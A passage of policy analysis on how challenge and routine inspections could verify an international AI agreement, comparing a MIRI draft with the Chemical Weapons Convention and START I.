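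MIRI based its challenge inspections on the Convention's but made them easier to block. The council has to agree by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. The inspections might work against other countries, but they wouldn't help either power check the rival it worries about most. An AI agreement would do much better with the Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

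Once the council approves an inspection, MIRI's draft requires the host to grant access within 24 hours, while the Convention allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. Officials may also watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Twenty-four hours is probably too short to empty a large data centre unnoticed, but it is long enough to delete logs or send a model's weights elsewhere over the internet. A challenge inspection is therefore much better at finding hidden chips than at proving what somebody did with them. To prove that, inspectors would need the host to preserve its records from the moment it receives the request.

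Routine inspections avoid much of the political difficulty, because nobody has to make an accusation. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. An AI agreement could set a yearly number of visits, with some sites drawn at random and others chosen by the technical body, which would give no reason. The inspectors would stay in practice, and an inspected government couldn't tell whether someone had informed on it.
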